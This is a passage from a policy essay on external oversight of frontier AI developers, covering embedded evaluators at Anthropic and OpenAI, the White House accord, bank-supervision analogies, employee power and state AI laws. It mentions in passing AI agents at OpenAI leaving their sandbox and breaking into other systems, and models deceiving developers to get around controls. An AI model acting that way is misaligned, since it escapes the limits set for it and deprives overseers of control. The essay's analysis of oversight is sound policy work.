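The first large result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. The assessment included about fifteen interviews and took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. That is roughly half a year's work for one person, which is not much for examining a company of Anthropic's size.

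The access let METR correct a misleading impression. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of the same report and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Someone who sees only the public version can't catch this kind of discrepancy.

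The public still has to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. METR was free to state its overall judgement of the risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. This reason is plausible, and it is a good one for anyone who wants slower development. But for this assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the much narrower categories it announced in October. METR had started work in August, so the older terms may have applied. Its next report should show whether the narrower terms make a difference.

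METR has also publicly contradicted its host. In May it reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report and did not think that the report "adequately supports its conclusion", partly because it relied on a small staff survey (METR (2026)). The review did not oblige Anthropic to change anything.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, lacks independence, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Rules for accountants would exclude an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit. The May review is some evidence that friendships have not silenced METR. More money can fix the staff shortage, but the objection about authority is much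 harder to answer, because Anthropic could end the arrangement tomorrow and would owe at most an explanation.

### How far OpenAI and others have followed

In September Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI as well. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding them for success. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

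Apollo Research's team of six has four months to examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the team's access as "scoped". Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. For example, if an engineer said that a monitor had been left off for a week and OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

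Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, gets six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member involved, decides on requests for more access, and pays for computing but not for Transluce's work.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
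|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and records | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts |
| What the company can keep out of reports | Narrow categories, under the October terms | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
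| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |

Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the kind behind the Hugging Face attack. It also cannot halt releases itself, but it sends its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which can, and it can take disputes directly to the committee. This access may turn out to be the most valuable term in any of these agreements, because the committee otherwise depends on OpenAI's own account of its models.

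Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Few employees with concerns about OpenAI will accept that, especially after it dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute that involved contact with METR.

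OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That is a fair defence of a pilot, but Altman did not mention a pilot when he made his promise. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the work further, perhaps too far for a definite finding. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI invited credible evaluators when nobody forced it to, but concludes that it has not kept Altman's pledge, and he seems right on both points.

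Google and Meta, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a month-long exercise early in 2026, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. Google and Meta have since signed an accord with the White House that commits them to outside evaluation, but not to giving evaluators the access an employee has.

### The White House accord

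President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

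1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during both training and use. They also cover models that break into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

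The accord creates no legal duties, which is presumably why Trump called it "morally binding". He had resisted calls for new AI safety rules and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also compared the document to a constitution. His adviser David Sacks presented it as companies "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start". The signatories left open the possibility of later laws, and Illinois has already decided to require outside audits of large developers.

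There is a serious case for self-policing. Companies understand their own systems and can change a test next week, while a legislature might need two years. Companies may also profit from being careful. Huang said "Safety is how trust is earned", and Rosenbacke and colleagues explain how that could work. A hospital can use an AI system only as fast as it can defend the decisions it makes with that system. If one developer can name the person who checked its model and the person who could have stopped it, hospitals will buy from that developer first. But this works only if customers ask for those names. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that otherwise the careful company pays for its controls and gets nothing back.

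Critics reply that all four layers leave the decision with the company. The external evaluator reports to a board committee, but the shareholders or founders whom the committee might need to restrain can usually replace its members. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg could do so alone. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published the day after the signing, warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on actual decisions. In the example with companies A and B, a moral commitment helps only if the damage to a company's reputation from breaking it outweighs the gain from racing. The damage might be that large, but customers did not leave OpenAI in large numbers after the Hugging Face attack became public.

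### What bank supervisors can do that evaluators can't

Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, who work in a large bank's offices all year. These examiners read internal reports, question staff and follow the bank's risks as they develop. The comparison is accurate in these respects.

One difference from bank supervision is funding. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks and pays its examiners from fees it charges all of them. A bank that dislikes a finding cannot stop paying, but it can occasionally switch regulators. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to another federal regulator with a reputation for leniency, and its fees went to the new regulator. AI companies can switch much more easily because they choose their own evaluators.

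The other difference is the ladder of powers:

- An examiner asks a question or raises a concern with managers.
- The supervisor sends a letter that lists the problems and sets a deadline for fixing them.
- If the bank doesn't comply, the supervisor issues a binding order, often with a fine.
- The supervisor restricts the business, for example by blocking dividends or freezing a product.
- In the worst case, the bank loses its licence.

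According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, supervisors use the milder measures a thousand times for every use of the most severe one. The letters work because the bank knows what will follow if it ignores them. In 2018, after Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its existing size until it improved its management. The restriction lasted more than seven years, and Wells Fargo kept serving its customers throughout, so this is probably the closest thing in banking to pacing.

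AI evaluators such as METR have one advantage over bank examiners in that they can publish their findings. Bank examiners must keep most of theirs secret, so depositors may learn of a problem only when the bank fails. METR lacks the examiners' power to give orders, however. A good arrangement for AI would give the supervisor both powers, since publication also lets outsiders judge whether it is doing its job.

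### Credit Suisse and the power nobody used

The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had broad powers over Credit Suisse. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that it had worried about the bank for years and used many of those powers, but never the strongest. In March 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend, and the Swiss government arranged for its rival UBS to take it over. FINMA said afterwards that it needed stronger tools.

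FINMA had a reason not to take the licence of one of the world's largest banks, because doing so could have started the panic it wanted to prevent. A regulator will probably not use such a drastic power until it is too late, and the bank knows this too. An evaluator whose only power was to shut down OpenAI would have the same problem. A threat to hold one release for 30 days is more believable because the power is much smaller.

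### Turning evaluators into supervisors

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving embedded evaluators the powers that Amodei's comparison leaves out. The evaluators would keep their desks and access, but the proposal would change who pays them, what happens after a disagreement and who makes the final decision.

The money would come from a fund that all participating companies pay into and an independent body runs. If five companies paid equal shares, one that left in anger would reduce the fund by a fifth instead of cutting off its evaluator entirely. Shares proportional to company size would protect the supervisors less, because the largest company might then supply half of the budget. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest testing for capture by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays their pension.

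Each concern would follow a written path with a time limit at every step. The supervisor would first raise it with a named senior person at the company, then with the board, and finally with the independent body. The paper doesn't set the limits, but if they were two, three and three days, a supervisor who discovered ten days before a launch that a model could shut down a power grid would get a binding decision within eight days. In the similar case at Anthropic, the trustees might have needed weeks to replace directors who disagreed with them.

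A named person who does not report to the chief executive would be able to stop three things:

- the start of a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- the release of a model above a stated level of capability
- the operation of autonomous agents outside a sandbox, meaning a closed test environment

The third item would need careful wording. Nobody at OpenAI gave its agents permission to leave their sandbox, so a supervisor who waited for a request would never have received one. But OpenAI's staff advised in June that the test could continue, and a supervisor who knew this could have treated the decision to continue as permission and halted the test. The contract should therefore require the company to report an escape immediately and let the supervisor stop an agent that is already running.

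This power needs limits too. Rosenbacke and colleagues want rules on what evidence a stop requires and how long it lasts, a quick appeal, and an emergency stop that only the independent body can extend. Supervisors would serve fixed terms and wait before taking a job at a company they had overseen. They would also have to record their decisions not to act, which is a sensible requirement given what happened at Credit Suisse.

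The supervisor would also publish how long each new system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If checking falls further behind with each generation, the company is starting new work before it understands the old, though neither number shows that a model is safe. At OpenAI, about two months passed between the first signs of trouble in May and the audit that revealed what they meant. Each company would state in advance which checks it must complete before the next step, and the supervisor could enforce that commitment under the contract.

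### A contract before a law

This could start without a new law. Anthropic's evaluators need an access agreement anyway, and that contract could also give them some veto power. The precedent is the New York clearing house, which the city's banks ran before the United States had a central bank. Until statute took over, the clearing house examined members when rumours spread about them, published the results, and suspended or expelled banks that failed the examination.

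A company bound only by a contract can leave when supervision matters most. It could withdraw, restructure or move its development abroad to avoid a stop that might waste years of work. Rosenbacke and colleagues hope that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers will insist on supervision as a condition of doing business, which would make leaving expensive. They accept that this will bind only willing companies and that lasting oversight needs a statute. To protect the first company to sign, the stops on training and release would take effect only once a set number of companies had joined. Rivals that jointly let one body hold back their products would probably also need protection from competition law.

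Nobody has tried this design at an AI company. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue for it using fifty older mechanisms, from the football referee to the product recall, and theories of accountability and control. They say that none of the theories establishes that the measures will work. The older mechanisms show that societies often give somebody the right to say no, but most of them concern dangers that are slower and better understood than those from AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

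We would learn more from a small trial than from a longer list of precedents. Anthropic alone decides when its misuse filters are good enough to end its current pause on releases. It could let SecureBio make that decision for the biological filters. Anthropic would lose little if SecureBio agreed with it, and everyone would see from any disagreement whether Anthropic accepts an outsider's refusal.

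### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta launched its Oversight Board in 2019 to let outsiders review and overrule its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. If the board rules that a post must stay up or come down, Meta has to comply. The board also recommends policy changes, which Meta must respond to publicly but can decline.

By mid-2026, the Oversight Board had issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026). Meta had adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part, an impressive share for nonbinding advice. But that figure is the board's own count, Yoshino and Lemos are both board members, and "in part" can cover anything from a token change to nearly everything recommended.

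Meta showed the limits of the arrangement in January 2025, when it announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. The decision affected far more posts than all the board's rulings combined, but the board could only criticise it afterwards because it was a matter of policy. An evaluator who could order changes to individual safety tests but had no say over releases would be in much the same position.

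Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to create similar bodies, with funding that the company cannot take back and members who serve fixed terms and can be removed only for good cause. These protections would also suit the supervisors in the Rosenbacke proposal. Meta's example is weaker evidence that an AI company would obey such a body, because restoring one post costs Meta almost nothing, while delaying a frontier model for a month could cost its developer billions of dollars.

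## Employees who want to slow down

A company can end an evaluator's contract, but it can't build a frontier model without researchers, and few people have the skills to replace them. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff used this dependence to bring Sam Altman back as chief executive, threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Employees who want slower development could try the same thing, but their threat is harder to make without a similar offer. A researcher who quits because her company is moving too fast may also get her best job offer from a rival, and taking it would help that rival move faster.

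Google's staff once stopped a project. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, in which Google's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, but employees gained no right to a say in later decisions. In February 2025 Google dropped the promise.

### The letter of July 2026

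On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of frontier companies, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter had 1,171 signatures a day later and more than 1,300 by September. The signers asked the US government to back international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI does the research that produces better AI. They thought the world might need to buy time if this research outran people's ability to understand or control the results, and that there was currently no way to do so.

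*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the staff did not ask anyone to pause or slow down yet. They also set no deadline, asked for no power for themselves and did not threaten to stop work. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went a little further in a personal comment, saying that companies should start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

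Signing the letter took little courage, because Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. The letter is therefore good evidence that people at every level of these companies want the option to slow down, but weak evidence that staff would defy their managers to get it.

The letter's effect on the companies' schedules is hard to see. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, links the letter to the pauses in training that OpenAI and Anthropic made while they investigated their models' break-ins, but the break-ins alone could explain the pauses. On 28 August, a month after the letter, OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than Astra.

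### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wang co-led work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and had coined the term "pacing", which the July letter made popular. Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable so that people could monitor it.

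OpenAI said its investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

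The three set out their side in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking a story about less monitorable models to The Information, and give a separate account for each of them:

- Korbak tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing as the investigation went on.
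- Balesni discussed his work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

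These accounts and OpenAI's could both be true. Balesni may have removed everything he thought sensitive while OpenAI considered some of what remained sensitive, and a company has a legitimate interest in keeping some technical secrets. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, accepted that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to disclose them. But he thought it crucial to know what kind of information could justify such a drastic step, as 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports. OpenAI has not said what kind of information was involved, so outsiders cannot judge who is right.

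The dismissals damage other employees' confidence whoever is right. An engineer who can't tell which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal may well avoid all such conversations. The three therefore asked OpenAI for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations. They also asked it not to make models harder to monitor and not to use the dismissals as an excuse to abandon embedded evaluators. OpenAI signed up METR and three other organisations in November, though with narrower access than Altman had promised.

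### What people achieve by leaving

Jacob Coxon resigned in early September after three years of researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Two Anthropic employees publicly backed him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

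He had been at Anthropic for only four months when he drew this attention. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would do later.

In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. On 3 October he explained in The Atlantic why he had quit. He wrote that OpenAI relied on releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerged, and that "the time for trial and error is over". He wanted layers of backup and slow, careful planning, as in nuclear power, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies don't know how to do this "but other people do".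 *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (Reuters, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it does pause training or hold back models when it needs to slow down. The company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that same week.

Coxon and Robinson could speak freely because they had left, but by leaving they gave up whatever influence they had inside. The company chooses their replacements, or decides not to replace them. According to The Next Web, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 after both leaders left, and its AGI Readiness team that October when its leader resigned. If the most worried people keep resigning, the remaining employees will be less worried on average, and managers will hear fewer objections at the next launch.

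### What whistleblower laws cover

Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing people for certain disclosures. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has included such rules since January 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in 2025.

| | California's SB 53 | Grassley's federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and contractors |
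| What they can disclose | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A security vulnerability, a breach of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate | Federal regulators, the US attorney general, Congress, or someone suitable inside the company |
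| Remedy | A lawsuit, with court orders against retaliation and payment of legal fees | A complaint to the Labor Department and then a lawsuit, with reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

An employee who sues under SB 53 must first show that her disclosure contributed to her punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a danger through it.

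These rules would probably have done little to protect the people who made news in 2026. Coxon trained models, a job SB 53 does not list. Both he and Robinson spoke to the public, and neither column of the table covers public statements. SB 53 probably does not protect anything Korbak told METR, because METR is not a public authority.

Now that Anthropic is a listed company, federal law also protects its employees if they report suspected fraud against investors. An engineer who believes that Anthropic has misdescribed its safeguards to shareholders can therefore report this to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The protection would not cover her for reporting a danger that Anthropic had described honestly.

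Better laws could close some of these gaps, but the company would still make the decision. Suppose an engineer reports that a new model can escape its test environment. Even if the law bars her managers from punishing her and the attorney general reads her report, the company can still put the model on sale. The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras doubts that even the protection from punishment will work well. In *Ethical and Safe AI Development* (2025), she expects companies to offset it with generous severance packages that require silence. There is some precedent for this, since until 2024 OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise it if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned.

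### A right to stop work

American workers may refuse a task if they reasonably fear death or serious injury and there is no time to call an inspector. The Supreme Court upheld this rule in 1980. The rule covers danger to the workers themselves, so a researcher could not rely on it to refuse to train a model that might help a stranger make a virus.

Swedish law goes further and lets employees' safety representatives halt work that poses an immediate and serious danger to an employee's life or health until a public inspector decides. If the inspector disagrees, the representative doesn't have to pay for the lost production. American coal miners have won a similar power by contract. Under the main national agreement between their union and mine operators, a safety committee of miners can have an area cleared when it finds imminent danger, and a member who does this arbitrarily can be removed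 from the committee.

An AI company could adopt the same design for dangers to the public, but giving every employee the right to stop a training run would be unwise. If 3,000 employees each did so by mistake once in ten years, the company would have 300 false alarms a year. With 40 elected safety representatives who made mistakes equally often, it would have four. Each stop might last 72 hours unless an outside evaluator extended it. That is enough time to examine a strange test result, and a mistaken stop of that length would not ruin the company.

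The right helps only if someone who holds it wants to use it. The OpenAI employees who advised against stopping the test behind the Hugging Face attack would not have used it, so it would have helped only if one of the representatives had known about the test and disagreed with them. No frontier company has publicly given its staff a right like this.

### Directors, unions and a second chamber

In large German companies, employees elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. The shareholders' side chooses the chair, who has the deciding vote if the two halves disagree. Employees can therefore delay decisions, bargain and see confidential documents, but they cannot outvote a united shareholders' side. In coal and steel companies, a 1951 law gives the deciding vote to a neutral member. The closest equivalent at a frontier AI company is the vote Anthropic's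 employees have when the founders dispute one of the trust's nominees for the board.

A union could negotiate limits on development in an agreement that an arbitrator enforces. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a rule that studios may not make them use AI in their work. But American employers have to bargain only over pay, hours and working conditions. A model's release date is probably none of these, so a company could refuse to discuss it, and the union could not lawfully strike to make it bargain. Many senior researchers also supervise others, and the law gives supervisors no right to bargain through a union.

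Unions at AI companies are weak so far. Google employees founded the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021, but it has never had the power to make Google negotiate a contract for Google's staff. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that about 300 DeepMind employees in London wanted to join a union, largely because of Google's military contracts.

Ferreras proposes the strongest arrangement. A company would have two chambers, one representing those who invest capital and the other those who invest labour. Together they would elect the top managers, and a major strategic decision would need a majority in each. She compares today's company to a Britain with a House of Lords and no House of Commons. She argues that AI changes too fast for regulators to follow, and that the people who build it learn of new dangers first. She therefore thinks society should give them a vote rather than only protect their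 right to complain.

The staff chamber could block any decision that counted as strategic. Much would depend on whether starting a training run counted, since managers could otherwise call the run routine research and avoid a vote. Ferreras knows of no company, outside worker-owned businesses, where a body representing employees has the same legal power as the board. Cooperatives show that workers can govern a business, but none has had to decide whether to give up a lead in frontier AI.

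### Would staff choose caution?

Giving employees power helps advocates of slower development only if employees agree with them. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. That would have been half the company in 2023, when about 700 people signed the letter to bring Altman back, but OpenAI now employs several times as many. Some who didn't sign may have fully agreed with it. Even a minority too small to win an election could make good use of a right to stop work, so the worried specialists may get more from 40 safety representatives than from a chamber elected by all employees.

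Employees also own shares. If a researcher has $10 million in stock and a delay would lower the price by 2%, the delay costs her $200,000. But in a secret ballot, her vote causes that loss only if it changes the result. If the chance of that is one in 1,000, voting for the delay costs her an expected $200. The shares may matter more by influencing what employees believe, since people with $10 million at stake may persuade themselves that the danger is small.

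The signers of 2026 are weak evidence that employees would vote to slow down their own companies against their financial interest. They asked for the means to slow their industry while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, but the limit they wanted would apply to everyone and so protect each company's position against its rivals. Nothing they requested would have delayed a product that year. Coxon is better evidence because he gave up Anthropic stock by leaving two months before he would have received any, although he still owns shares in OpenAI. But he is only one person, and thousands of employees might vote differently.

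Employees may not have much time to win formal rights while companies still depend on them. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A company that succeeds will need fewer researchers and have less to fear if they threaten to stop work.

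## State laws: from a power to block releases to a duty to report

AI companies can dismiss their evaluators and researchers, but not a state's attorney general. In 2024 and 2025, legislators in California and New York passed bills that would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. One governor vetoed the bill, and the other had it rewritten to remove the ban. California, New York and Illinois now have frontier AI laws, which mainly require companies to publish safety rules, follow them and report serious incidents.

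### What SB 1047 would have allowed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a measure of computing power) at a cost above $100 million. The bill barred developers from offering a covered model to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable "critical harm." Such harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

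The ban also covered use inside the company. A developer could train and test a risky model but could not use it for other work, such as writing the company's software.

Nobody had to approve a model in advance. The developer assessed its own model and sent the attorney general a signed statement of compliance within 30 days after release. The attorney general could ask a court to order a model off the market if she thought it too dangerous, or to halt a training run that had begun without the required safeguards. The power to stop a developer therefore belonged to a judge, who would usually have used it after the release.

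The required safeguards included the ability to shut down the training run and every copy of the model that the developer controlled. The developer's own safety protocol would set out when to do this, so the state gained no power of its own to shut a model down.

The bill would also have created a Board of Frontier Models with nine members, including an expert in AI safety and someone from the AI industry. The board would have approved the state's regulations and guidance but not individual models. A cautious member could have influenced which models the law covered and how auditors examined their developers, but whoever appointed her could have removed her at will.

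If a violation caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, the developer could be fined 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, those fines would be $100 million and $300 million.

### The veto and what came after

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that it regulated models based on their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected to strict standards for a large system's most basic functions, and wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He agreed with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Wiener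 told KQED that the harms in question were ones "people are trying to perpetrate today".

Newsom had a point about size. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold every year from 2027, but the $100 million minimum was fixed in the statute, so the bill would not have covered a dangerous model that cost $20 million. That is a reason to cover more models, not to exempt the largest ones. His complaint about basic functions is weaker still, because a model that can help design a virus is no safer if most customers use it for email.

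Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which also sets coverage by size but covers fewer companies. It applies mainly to developers with annual revenue over $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 dropped the release ban, the board and the attorney general's express right to seek court orders. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that the law also lacks the "kill switch" and outside audits of earlier proposals. Wiener had softened SB 53 after industry lobbyists complained about early drafts, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

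The text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) keeps the safety document in a different form. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, applies safeguards and considers both when deciding on a release. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and, normally every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use.

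SB 53 lets a company write the standard for its own releases, whereas SB 1047 left that standard to the legislature. A company that firmly promises to hold back certain models is legally bound to do so, but a vague framework creates almost no legal duty.

SB 53 also narrowed what counts as an incident. Under SB 1047, a developer had to report any event that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting on its own or a serious failure of controls. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified. Under SB 53, most reportable incidents involve death, injury or a full catastrophe. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could argue that the attack fell outside this definition because it injured nobody, so the law may not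 cover the best-known warning of 2026.

### How New York's ban disappeared

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer could not have deployed a frontier model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. The attorney general could have sought court orders and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* explained that a company would have had to withhold a model if its own tests revealed such a risk.

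A New York governor can change a bill that has already passed by agreeing on "chapter amendments" with legislative leaders, signing the original bill and relying on the legislature to pass the changes afterwards. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) found that Governor Kathy Hochul had done this with about one bill in seven, more than any predecessor. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that in December 2025 she returned the RAISE Act with its text crossed out and a near-copy of SB 53 in its place.

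The replacement contained no ban on risky releases, and legislators did not get it restored. The final text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* omits both the ban and the clause on court orders, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026. The original was due to take effect after 90 days, so a literal reading suggests that New York had a release ban for about a week in March 2026.

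Hochul removed the ban by adopting text the industry had pressed for. Axios reported that AI companies and startups had urged her to bring the bill closer to SB 53. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) named the trade groups NetChoice and American Innovators Network among the bill's opponents. Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure* reported that the bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, blamed "Big Tech and VC bullies". None of these accounts shows a company asking Hochul to delete the ban in particular, but a specific request was unnecessary because copying SB 53 removed it.

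City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes some of what legislators got back. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days, and must do so as soon as they reasonably believe one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can add reporting requirements.

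The final act also bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists owners, addresses and contacts. Although the requirement resembles a licence, the act gives the office no grounds for refusing a statement because a model is dangerous. A company that ignores the rule owes $1,000 a day, on top of its share of the office's costs.

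### Illinois sends in auditors

On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, making Illinois the third state with such a law, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that only Illinois requires annual independent audits. California's expert group had recommended outside audits, and the RAISE Act as introduced required them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says Hochul's rewrite removed the audit requirement, but the version the legislature passed already lacked it.

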